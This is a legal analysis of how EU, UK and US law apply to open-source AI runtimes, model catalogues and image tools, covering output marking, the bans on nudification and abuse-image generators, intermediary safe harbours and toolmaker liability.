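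Marks have to withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks on the output. The guidelines don't cover users who delete the marking code before generating anything, which is easy in an open-source program. Someone who does this for personal use doesn't seem to break Article 50. But a company that markets the altered program under its own name becomes the provider of a new system and has to mark that system's output.

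Providers can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026. Signatories can use it to show that they comply once the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, have approved it as adequate (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). Providers who don't sign may face closer scrutiny, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*.

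### A volunteer's runtime

A student probably has no duties under the Act if they publish a runtime with a simple chat page but no model, use the MIT licence and earn nothing from it. The program is a component, its licence brings it within the exemption in Article 25(4), and the student is not engaged in commercial activity.

The student's position is less certain if they add a small model to the installer so that beginners can start immediately, because the program is then a complete system. The student still isn't placing it on the market, but a business that downloads it might argue that the student put it into service by supplying it directly for first use. If a court agreed, the student would have to mark the program's output. That would be a heavy burden for a volunteer, and the Commission could usefully rule out that interpretation.

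### A company's tool with its own model catalogue

Ollama Inc., for example, publishes an open-source runtime under its own name, offers a catalogue of other developers' models and sells a cloud service.

The company isn't normally the provider of the models in its catalogue, because under the 2025 guidelines a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider. The company isn't a distributor either, because the Act's definition covers only those who make AI systems available, and a model alone is not a system. But if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from a model's distribution and use, a company that builds the model into a system and markets that system in the EU becomes the model's provider.

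When customers chat with a model through the cloud service, the service is an AI system and the company has to mark the answers. The local program is harder to classify, because the company can argue that the program ships without a model and that each user chooses one. On balance, though, the company seems to be supplying a system, since it chose what to put in the catalogue and wrote the command that downloads a model and starts a conversation. If so, it has to mark the text from every catalogue model that people run with that command.

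If the local program is a system, the company should also be careful how it describes the program, because the description could make it high-risk. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, as summarised by Mayer Brown, a provider who presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without excluding high-risk uses, would be treated as intending those uses too.

A clear one-sentence exclusion could also save the company a great deal of work. An employer who adapts the program to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(2) then requires the company, as the original provider, to supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. However, the exclusion wouldn't protect job applicants if employers ignored it.

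### A published quantized model

A hobbyist who makes a 4-bit copy of an open-weight model and uploads it to Hugging Face is almost certainly not its provider, because the change falls far below the compute threshold and there is probably no commercial activity. A company that published the same file would be acting commercially, but the change would still fall below the threshold. Neither has to mark the model's output, since Article 50 applies to AI systems rather than models.

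Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI model for a high-risk system, and its open-source exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. If a recruitment company downloaded the hobbyist's copy and used it to rank applicants, the two would still seem to need an agreement, even though the hobbyist may never learn that the company exists. Schnurr raises a similar problem about online services that AI agents call without their operators' knowledge. The recruitment company could avoid the problem by making its own copy from the developer's weights. That would also be safer, because the company could then control the precision and chat template and test the result.

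### An image interface with a default model

The clearest of the four cases is a company that publishes a graphical program for making images and includes a model with it. Users can turn a description into a picture as soon as they install the program, so it is an AI system and the company is its provider. The company must mark every image the system generates and offer a way to detect the marks, even if another company trained the model or the program uses the GPL. The Article 5 ban on systems that make intimate images without consent can also apply.

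The company could avoid some of these duties by removing the default model and asking users to choose their own. It would then have a better argument that it supplies only a component. If someone added a model at home for personal use, there might be no provider who had to mark the images. The incentive to remove the default model is a bad one, because a company that includes one can choose a model whose developer left explicit pictures out of the training data, and many users would never replace it.

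## When is it a crime or a prohibited practice to supply the tool itself?

A company that includes a model with its image program may have duties beyond marking the pictures. Between June and December 2026, rules against supplying software that makes fake nudes took effect in the UK, Minnesota and the EU. Legislators were mainly targeting nudify apps, but some of the wording could also cover general tools that people misuse to make fake nudes.

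### What the EU bans

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexual activity, without the person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added both bans, includes wholly synthetic material in the second, so the child doesn't have to exist.

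The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, nudes of people who don't exist, or programs that only brighten or sharpen an intimate picture without exposing more of the body. In April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had supported a ban in *Addition to the AI Act* but wanted it to spare legitimate uses. These exclusions partly meet that concern.

Without further conditions, the two bans would threaten almost any capable image generator. Article 5(1a), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, prohibits supplying a system in only two cases:

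1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards have to prevent the outcome reliably and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

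A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. But a provider can't avoid the ban just by writing a disclaimer, because the system still needs safeguards against foreseeable abuse.

Under recital 12 of the amending regulation, a company that sells a program for making intimate pictures of consenting adults should distribute it in a way that lets the company reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. That is very hard with software that runs offline, because a ticked box doesn't prove that the person consented.

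The ban on use is narrower than the ban on supply. It applies only to a deployer who uses a system to make the forbidden material, and someone acting privately is not a deployer. A man who makes fake nudes of a neighbour on his home computer therefore seems to fall outside the AI Act altogether and to be a matter for national criminal law, even if the company that supplied the program has broken the Act.

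The Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover banned systems, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* points out. But maintainers who supply only a component, or who aren't acting commercially, may still fall outside the ban.

### Three image programs under the EU ban

The table applies the conditions to three products. The add-on in the last column is a LoRA that undresses people in photographs and comes with a ready-made workflow.

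| Question | Image runtime without a model | Graphical interface with a default model | Same interface with a community add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Probably not | Yes | Yes, but the add-on alone may not be |
| Is abuse the intended purpose? | No | No | Yes for the add-on's author, no for the interface's company |
| Is abuse foreseeable without significant modification? | Only if adding a model is insignificant | Depends on the model | Depends on how users install add-ons |
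| What could the supplier do? | Filter prompts and pictures | Choose a safer model, filter prompts and pictures | Also remove the add-on from its own catalogue |

The runtime's maintainers have a good argument that a program without a model is only a component. They would be unwise to rely on arguing that users must modify the program first, because neither the article nor the recitals define "significant technical modification", and copying a model file into a folder takes a minute and no programming.

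The company with a default model has to look closely at what that model can do. If the model edits uploaded photographs and will remove someone's clothes on request, the abuse is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. If the model's developer left explicit pictures out of the training data, the company has a much better case. The rule on child abuse material can apply even if the model doesn't accept photographs and can't reproduce a real person's face, so a company could satisfy the rule on intimate images and still break the one on child abuse material.

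Recital 12's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, and detecting abuse. A maker of local software can use most of these but can't watch what its users do. The recital suggests tracking and reporting misuse only for providers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a website.

Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also account for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification, so a filter that users can turn off in a menu would probably do little to meet this standard.

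Open-source code makes this harder. Someone who deletes the line that runs the filter has modified the program, but with a guide to copy from, the change may take no longer than using a menu. If courts considered such a change insignificant, a filter alone would rarely be enough for an open-source program with a capable model, and the company would have to choose a model that can't make the pictures. A filter that everyone knew how to remove might be enough if courts considered any change to the code significant. Neither result is attractive, and a court could sensibly look at how many ordinary users make the change.

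The recital sets a looser standard for repairs after release. When people get around a safeguard, the provider need only take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, given its distribution strategy, "such as open-source releases". A provider in the position of FaceFusion's maintainers, who can't make anyone install an update, could argue that it can't reasonably be expected to do more than publish a stronger filter. The phrase about open-source releases applies only to the duty to correct misuse, though preventive measures must also be reasonable for the specific system.

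A test of safeguards against child abuse material may produce an illegal image if it gets past the filter. Recital 13 allows legitimate testing for compliance, but only where national law provides a defence. A small company may need to work with a specialist body just to show that its filter is adequate.

The EU ban may not cover the person who wrote the undressing add-on, even though they are the most obviously blameworthy. A LoRA is only part of a system, and a volunteer who gives one away may not be placing anything on the market. The ban could apply more easily to the company behind the interface. If its program offers the add-on in a built-in catalogue, with a button to install it, the company would struggle to argue that installing it is a significant modification. It would have a better argument if users had to find the file elsewhere and install it by hand. In either case, the company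 could run an output classifier on every picture, whichever add-on produced it.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). The final version could help maintainers most by giving examples of what counts as a significant modification, including adding a model, installing an add-on and deleting a filter from source code.

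### The first days of the EU ban

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000, and a company with a turnover of €1 billion could owe up to €70 million. The maximum for failing to mark AI output is lower, at €15 million or 3%. A company that was already thinking of removing its default model to avoid the marking duty now has a stronger reason to do so.

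National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office supervises AI systems built on general-purpose models when the same company or group developed both. A company that packages another developer's model with its own interface would usually answer to a national authority. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament had warned the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The Commission notes that people can also go directly to court.

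*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. Such sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight started undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

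The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban covers only identifiable people and the person in the test didn't exist. But the sites seemed to rely mainly on tick boxes and pop-up warnings about consent, and it wasn't clear that they could stop anyone from uploading a real person's photo. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either to see how the sites process uploads or to have legal protection for testing them with real photos that people donate.

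At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The label doesn't show which runtime they used. Even if it did, the operator who combined the parts into a nudify service would be the provider of the banned system, and the runtime's maintainers would have supplied a general component.

The Commission sent its first inquiries to large distributors. On the day the ban began, it used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading through their services. These companies can make a nudify app much harder for a teenager to find without writing or changing an image runtime.

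### The UK's crime of supplying an intimate-image generator

Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer "a thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images, which are roughly fake nude or sexual pictures that look like real photographs of someone. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

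A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form or a service. This covers a LoRA file as well as a complete app, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the file is an AI system. The offence also doesn't require commercial activity. A volunteer who gives away an undressing add-on may fall outside the EU ban but would have little defence in an English court.

The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. The prosecution doesn't have to prove what the maintainer privately intended. A jury could look at the program's name, advertising, sample pictures and recommended add-ons. A general image runtime with ordinary documentation should not meet this test, even though some people misuse it. A face swapper might meet it if its developers promote it on a pornographic website.

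The definition also includes things for "facilitating the creation" of the images. Read literally, that phrase might cover every image runtime and even graphics card drivers. The reasonable-person test prevents this, because a program that someone could use to make fake nudes isn't necessarily made for that purpose.

The basic offence doesn't mention consent. A developer who makes a tool for consenting adults therefore needs the defence in the Act, for which they must prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the depicted person's consent. A filter such as FaceFusion's could help show both that the program isn't for making intimate images and that its maintainers tried to prevent them. But a prosecutor could ask why they hadn't taken some further step, such as fixing a bypass they knew about.

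Lead maintainers who act through an organisation can still be personally guilty of the offence. If a company commits it with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. The same rule covers people who manage an unincorporated association. Some volunteer projects with a name, a shared account and a few recognised leaders might qualify as one, although many probably lack the formal agreement usually needed. UK companies and associations can also commit the offence by acting abroad.

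The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance for police, published in October, and describes the offences as covering "nudification tools". Courts don't have to follow the guidance, and the Act's wording is broader than that description. It could cover a face-swapping program that puts a person's face on a naked body but never removes anyone's clothes.

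### The separate offence for child abuse images

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer a thing made or adapted for that use. Realistic images and some drawings both count. The official text of July 2026 marked the section as not yet in force.

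Someone accused of possessing or supplying a generator has no "all reasonable steps" defence, but they do have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. This defence could matter to publishers of quantized models. Suppose a hobbyist uses a script to make 4-bit copies of several hundred image models, and one turns out to be a model that offenders built to produce abuse images. The hobbyist could use the defence if the model had an innocent name and description. If its page described the purpose, they would have had cause to suspect it, whether or not they read the page.

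A general image runtime falls outside this offence because nobody made or adapted it to create abuse images. People who adapt a copy for that purpose commit the offence, but the original maintainers don't become guilty merely because their licence allowed the adaptation.

Both UK offences contain exemptions for internet services. A service doesn't commit the offence by carrying data for users or temporarily storing it to speed up transmission. To be exempt, a service that hosts files, such as a model hub, must remove a generator or block access to it promptly after learning what it is. The hosting exemption covers information from users who aren't acting under the service's authority or control. A company could rely on it for add-ons that strangers upload to its catalogue, but not for a model that its own staff package and publish.

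### American laws against tools

Minnesota's HF 1606, which took effect on 1 August 2026, is the broadest of the American laws discussed here. It forbids website operators, software developers and others from allowing users to create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. If each image counted as a violation, a developer could owe $50 million for a hundred images.

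The word "allowing" suits a hosted service, which can block a request, but is much harder to apply to a developer who published a program last year and has no contact with the person now running it. Minnesota could argue that such a developer allows everything the program can do. The developer could reply that allowing a use requires the power to stop it. If Minnesota's argument succeeded, maintainers would face more risk under HF 1606 than under the EU ban, which at least takes into account whether their safeguards were reasonable.

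xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. A district judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because the company had waited almost three months after the law's passage and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues. xAI had asked for an order preventing enforcement against itself, so other developers shouldn't assume that they are protected without checking the order's terms. The company also says that Grok Imagine has rigorous protections, and it has begun suing users whom it accuses of getting around them.

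Two other states have narrower laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 allows civil claims against people who distribute software whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. It could cover a model that imitates one singer, but almost certainly not a general speech or image runtime. California's AB 621, in effect since January 2026, covers people who knowingly help others make or spread sexual deepfakes. It presumes that a company is doing so if the company receives evidence about a deepfake pornography site and still provides a service the site needs more than 30 days later.

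### Which tests could reach a general tool?

The table compares how each law would treat a general image program that its maintainers don't advertise for abuse.

| Law | Central test | Effect of safeguards | Likely result for the general program |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban, intended purpose | What the provider says the system is for | Could help to prove consent | Not banned |
| EU ban, foreseeable abuse | Foreseeable result and inadequate safeguards | Decisive | Banned if it includes a capable model and weak safeguards |
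| UK section 99 | What a reasonable person would think it is for | A defence, if the supplier took all reasonable steps | Probably lawful |
| UK section 72 | Whether someone made or adapted it for abuse images | No separate defence | Probably lawful |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Whether the developer allowed the image | Uncertain | Possibly unlawful |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Primary purpose or function | Little direct effect | Lawful |
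| California AB 621 | Knowing help | Stopping after notice helps | Lawful unless the maintainers knowingly help |

A primary-function test protects general-purpose tools, but it can also protect a tool that does a lot of harm. If people make a million pictures with a program and 50,000 are fake nudes of real people, abuse accounts for only 5% of the pictures, so it is hardly the program's primary function. Under the EU's foreseeability test, the same program could be illegal if it came with a model that readily made those pictures and nobody had added a reasonable safeguard.

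Purpose tests have a different weakness. A supplier can remove incriminating words from its website without changing the software. The UK's reasonable-person test handles this better than a test based only on the supplier's description, because a jury can also consider how the program works and which add-ons its maintainers recommend. But it gives honest developers less certainty, because they have to predict how strangers will see their project.

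A knowledge test gives maintainers more warning. Nearly everyone who publishes image software knows that some people will abuse it, but California's presumption depends on evidence about a particular service. A maintainer who received such evidence couldn't take back code the service had already copied, but could close its paid account, stop answering its support requests and remove its add-on from their catalogue.

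## Do the legal protections for internet intermediaries cover software that users run themselves?

What a company knows about its users' wrongdoing also matters under the laws that protect internet intermediaries, the companies that carry or store other people's information online. If someone posts a lie about a neighbour, the company that hosts the website usually isn't liable. Maintainers who call their software a neutral conduit seem to be asking for the same protection. But legislators wrote these laws for online services, and someone who publishes a program for others to run may not be providing one.

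### The three services that EU law protects

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) protects three kinds of service, each on its own conditions.

| Service | What the company does | Examples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | Carries a user's information over a network, or gives access to the network | Virtual private networks, wireless access points | Doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or choose or change the information |
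| Caching | Keeps temporary copies so that it can pass information on more efficiently | Content delivery networks, reverse proxies | Doesn't change the information, and quickly removes its copy on learning that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered its removal |
| Hosting | Stores information at a user's request | Web hosting, cloud computing, file sharing | Doesn't know about illegal content, or quickly removes it after finding out |

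A company that meets the conditions isn't liable for its users' illegal information under any area of law, though a court can still order it to end an infringement. If it doesn't meet them, it loses the exemption, and whether it is liable then depends on other EU or national law.

Intermediaries also have duties, such as naming a contact point for authorities and users and explaining in their terms how they moderate content. But Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users send or store.

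### A runtime on the user's own computer

When someone uses llama.cpp on a laptop to write a phishing email, the prompt never leaves the laptop. The maintainers don't carry it over a network, so they aren't a conduit, and they don't store it, so they aren't caching or hosting it. The Act also covers only services provided at a distance and at the user's individual request. The maintainers supplied a program and take no part in what the user does with it.

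The answer is the same when an office runs vLLM on one machine for 20 employees. The software sends prompts and answers over a network, but the office operates it, not the maintainers. Similarly, an internet provider is a conduit, but the manufacturer of its routers is not. A runtime also fits the definition of a conduit poorly, because a conduit has to leave the information unchanged and a runtime generates new text from a question.

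Automatic updates don't change this. When Ollama's Mac and Windows programs fetch a new version, the company does provide something at a distance, but the information is its own, not a user's.

Maintainers who only publish a runtime therefore have neither the Act's immunity nor its duties. "Neutral conduit" is only a metaphor for what they do, though it may still be a good moral argument for not blaming them. Lacking immunity makes no difference to maintainers who wouldn't be liable anyway. Lacking the protection of the ban on general monitoring duties, which covers only intermediaries, could matter more. If a government wanted to make runtimes scan every prompt, maintainers would have to rely on other law, such as the right to privacy.

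Article 2(5) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, leaves the Digital Services Act's liability rules unchanged. A host therefore keeps its protection when the file it stores is an AI model, but the AI Act doesn't turn toolmakers into intermediaries.

### Ollama's catalogue and cloud service

The Act applies to each service separately, so one company can count as a host for part of its business and have no protection for the rest. The table shows how this applies to things a company such as Ollama might do.

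| Activity | Likely status | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the local program | Not an intermediary service | None |
| Storing a model that a stranger uploads | Hosting | Yes, if the company removes illegal content once it knows |
| Publishing a model that its own staff chose and converted | The company's own information | None |
| Storing a cloud customer's files | Hosting | Yes, on the same condition |
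| Generating an answer in the cloud | Unsettled | Probably none |

As under the UK's hosting exemption, it matters who put a model in the catalogue. Ollama would be a host for a model that Alibaba uploaded, but not for a copy of it that Ollama's staff quantized and published.

Answers from models run in the cloud are harder to classify. The Act's preamble lists cloud computing as a form of hosting, so a company that only rents out GPUs can claim protection for what customers store on them. But customers don't supply the answers they get from a model on Ollama's servers. Ollama could argue that the customer's prompt determined the answer, though the company supplied and ran the model that generated it.

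A company's protection for models that strangers upload depends largely on what it knows. General awareness that some users store illegal material doesn't count as knowledge, so a complaint that the site is full of deepfake models wouldn't be enough. A link to one LoRA, with evidence that it reproduces the face of a known abuse victim, probably would be, because a careful company could identify the file and see what was wrong with it. The company would then have to remove the file quickly to keep its protection. When someone claims damages, the company can also lose its protection if it knows facts that make the illegality obvious.

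This system suits pictures better than models. As *Moderating Model Marketplaces* explains, a model can contain illegal content, because it may memorise and reproduce its training data, but it is also a tool with many uses. A complaint that someone made a deepfake with Stable Diffusion doesn't make Stable Diffusion itself illegal content. The paper, which came out before the AI Act, concludes that neither the rules for platforms nor the rules for AI fully cover sites that host models.

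A host doesn't lose its protection by checking uploads in good faith. Ollama could test models or compare their chat templates with the developers' originals and still be protected as a host. But if the company found something illegal, it would know about it and would have to act.

### When a host stops being neutral

The EU's Court of Justice set out the main test in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), which concerned copyright infringement on a video platform and a file-sharing service. It held that such companies can rely on the hosting exemption unless they play an active role that gives them knowledge of, or control over, what users upload. The knowledge must be of specific illegal acts. The court's press release describes neutral conduct as "merely technical, automatic and passive", meaning that the company neither knows nor controls what it stores.

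By that standard, a catalogue would stay neutral if its software converted every upload to GGUF, but not if an employee picked out an undressing model, wrote an enthusiastic description and put it on the front page. The Act also denies protection to a company that deliberately works with a user to break the law, for example by advertising its service for that purpose. Offering privacy doesn't by itself count as such collaboration, even if nobody can identify the users.

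On 16 June 2026 the court's Grand Chamber made the test stricter. Dirkzwager's *New CJEU judgment* explains that a company exercises control if, in its own interest, it uses an algorithm to decide how and in what order to show users' information. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability*, the ruling will probably matter beyond the cases before the court. An alphabetical list of models would probably be safe, but ranking models by how many cloud subscriptions they sold would be much riskier.

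The ruling applied the older directive from which the Digital Services Act took its exemptions. The law firm Linklaters thinks that either knowledge or control may now be enough to lose the protection, but that the court could decide differently under the Act, which imposes many duties in exchange for protection. The Act's preamble also states that offering a search function or personalized recommendations doesn't prove specific knowledge, though this helps providers less if control alone is enough to lose the protection.

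Even a neutral host can face claims under data protection law. Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) reports that in *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the hosting exemption doesn't cover infringements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A host could well face such a claim over a page that offers a LoRA imitating a private person and shows sample pictures of her.

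### Section 230 and "access software providers"

The main American protection is section 230 of the Communications Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. The Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025) gives the usual three-part test. Section 230 protects a defendant if:

1. the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service";
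2. the claim is based on information that another "information content provider" supplied;
3. the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

Section 230 doesn't limit federal criminal law, so it couldn't stop a federal prosecution over a model that produces child abuse images. It doesn't limit intellectual property law either, but courts disagree about whether that exception includes state law. According to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026), the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, applies section 230 to state intellectual property claims, while courts elsewhere mostly don't. Section 230 might therefore not protect a toolmaker sued under Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

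Unlike the EU's rules, section 230 expressly mentions software makers. An interactive computer service can be an "access software provider" that enables multiple users to reach a server. That term covers anyone who provides software, including server software, or "enabling tools" that perform any of several listed functions, such as filtering, analysing, transmitting, displaying or translating content. vLLM fits this description well because it is server software that lets many people reach one machine, receives their prompts and sends back answers.

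A program that one person runs might also qualify under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). Zango sued because Kaspersky's security program, which people installed on their own computers, blocked Zango's advertising software. The court held that Kaspersky was an access software provider because its program filtered content and gave customers access to the company's update servers. Zango objected that nearly all commercial programs can update themselves online. Goldman, in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)*, agreed with the result but was uneasy about letting such a common feature qualify. On the court's reasoning, Ollama could point to the servers from which its program fetches models and updates. But someone who runs llama.cpp offline, with a model file from a friend, isn't using a server that the maintainers provide.

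*Zango* concerned a different part of section 230, which protects people who give others the technical means to block objectionable material. The court noted that word processors and video games wouldn't get that protection because they don't filter anything. The protection could help maintainers who add a safeguard. If ComfyUI's maintainers made it refuse to load LoRAs on a blocklist and the creator of one sued them for lost business, they could cite *Zango*. One judge warned, however, that companies might abuse the rule to block competitors. The protection would probably do little against a victim who complained that the tool had no filter.

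### Who supplied the model's answer?

Maintainers who qualify as access software providers still have to show that the harmful information came from someone else. Under section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is its content provider. This definition is a serious problem for a company such as OpenAI, which both trains and runs its model. According to the magazine Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230 as a congressman, thinks it shouldn't protect a chatbot's maker in that position. AI companies can reply that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote. An article in the Daily Journal argues that this defense should fail if the false statement didn't exist until the chatbot produced it.

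Maintainers of a local tool have a better argument, because they neither trained the model nor wrote the prompt. If a man asks for a fake nude of his neighbour, he is plainly responsible for the picture, at least in part, which makes him another content provider. Courts also ask whether the defendant directly and materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. A general runtime arguably makes no such contribution, because it does the same calculations for a fake nude as for a birthday card.

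The argument is much weaker when nobody asked for the harmful content. Suppose a tenant asks a charity's chatbot about repairs, and it generates a made-up criminal record for the landlord. The tenant didn't supply the accusation, and the model's developer may never have heard of the landlord. A content provider has to be a person or an organisation, so the maintainers may have no other provider to point to. The material contribution rule doesn't solve this, because courts use it to decide when a defendant shares responsibility for someone else's content, and here the content may not be anyone else's.

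Recent rulings on generative AI involve online platforms, so they are only a rough guide to software that users run themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts two lines of cases from federal courts in California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a platform kept its section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), the courts thought that section 230 might not cover using AI to improve or rewrite advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that if other courts agree, platforms could be liable for advertising that their own AI tools produce. A runtime is closer to these advertising tools than to a moderation system, because it produces the content.

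Courts have become more reluctant to dismiss such cases early, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). A defence that succeeds only after two years of litigation may come too late for a volunteer.

### Claims about design

Plaintiffs can also avoid section 230 by suing over how a product works instead of what a company published. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the plaintiffs argued that a chatbot was a defective product after a teenager who had talked with it for months killed himself. The company didn't rely on section 230, which a commentator in Fortune (2025) took as a sign that AI companies doubt the defense would work.

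Courts have responded differently to claims that a service was badly designed. In *Doe v. City of Warwick* (2025), a man sued the maker of a service for anonymous police tips after someone used it to harass him. The court treated his complaints about poor design and missing warnings as product claims outside section 230, a decision that Goldman calls clearly wrong. In *Amy v. Apple* (2025), people shown in abuse images argued that Apple should have built in a tool to detect known images. The court cited an earlier ruling that rejected the same arguments, and it saw problems with the claims under section 230 and with the allegations about what Apple knew.

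Among claims over runtimes, those about security defects are the easiest to separate from publishing. If a stranger used the Bleeding Llama vulnerability to steal a company's passwords, the company would be complaining about Ollama's code, not anything Ollama published for others. A complaint that ComfyUI has no filter is closer to *Amy*, although ComfyUI's users create new images, while Apple's users were sharing existing ones.

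Congress could also narrow or repeal section 230. Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from it, and the *PROTECT Act*, a House bill from January 2026, would repeal it entirely. Repeal would take much more protection from a company with a catalogue full of other people's models than from the maintainers of a plain runtime, whose defence under the section is already uncertain.

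### A catalogue of other people's software

*EZ Lynk* is probably the closest American case to Ollama's position. EZ Lynk sells a device that plugs into a car, along with a phone app and a cloud service from which drivers download other companies' software to reprogram the engine. Some of that software disables the car's pollution controls, and the US government sued EZ Lynk under the Clean Air Act. A district court dismissed the claim because EZ Lynk had only distributed other people's programs.

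In August 2025 the Second Circuit reversed that decision. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with two makers of the unlawful software before launching its system, and that it ran a Facebook support group with one of them. If so, EZ Lynk had courted these companies and helped develop the unlawful software. The court decided only whether the case could continue, so EZ Lynk may still show that the allegations are false.

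The judges left open whether software counts as "information" under section 230, but noted that two other appeals courts have held that it does. One of them, the Ninth Circuit, also treated Apple's failure to remove a malicious app from its App Store as a protected publishing decision. Ollama would therefore have a good argument for protection if a stranger uploaded a harmful model and the company did nothing to encourage it.

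Goldman objects that the reasoning in *EZ Lynk* could threaten every app store, since they all set technical requirements and work with developers to make their apps run properly. The same worry applies to toolmakers who help a model's developers before release so that the model works on the day it comes out. With an ordinary chat model, that help doesn't contribute to anything unlawful. But a company that gave the same help to the developer of an undressing add-on, and then answered users' questions about it, would look a lot like EZ Lynk.

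### Copyright safe harbours

Copyright falls outside section 230, so Congress created separate safe harbours in section 512 of the Copyright Act. They cover carrying data, caching, storing material for users, and linking to online material. The storage safe harbour applies to material on a system that a company controls or operates. To qualify, the company must register an agent to receive complaints, remove infringing material after a proper notice, and have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

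Ollama could do all of this for a catalogue of uploaded models, but llama.cpp's maintainers can't remove a picture from someone's laptop, and their users have no accounts to close.

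## When do courts hold a toolmaker liable for what users do?

Even when no safe harbour protects a maintainer, a victim has to show that the maintainer is legally responsible for what a user did. The victim can argue that the maintainer helped or encouraged the wrongdoer, which is called secondary liability, or that the maintainer was careless or supplied a defective product.

Five decisions set out much of the American law on secondary liability, though none is about AI. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is about guns, and its *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) is about internet connections. Together they review the three older cases. In all five, the companies knew or could expect that some customers would break the law, but that alone was never enough to make them liable.

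| Case | What the company supplied | What it knew or could expect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sony v. Universal* (1984) | Video recorders | Some buyers would make illegal copies | Not liable |
| *Grokster* (2005) | File-sharing programs | Users were infringing on a huge scale | Could be liable, because it had encouraged them |
| *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) | Social media | Supporters of the terrorist group ISIS used it | Not liable |
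| *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) | Guns | Some dealers, not identified, sold to traffickers | Not liable |
| *Cox v. Sony* (2026) | Internet access | Particular connections had been used to infringe | Not liable |

### Copyright, from video recorders to internet access

If someone uses ComfyUI to make and sell pictures of a film studio's cartoon character, the studio may want to sue ComfyUI's maintainers because they are easier to find than the seller.

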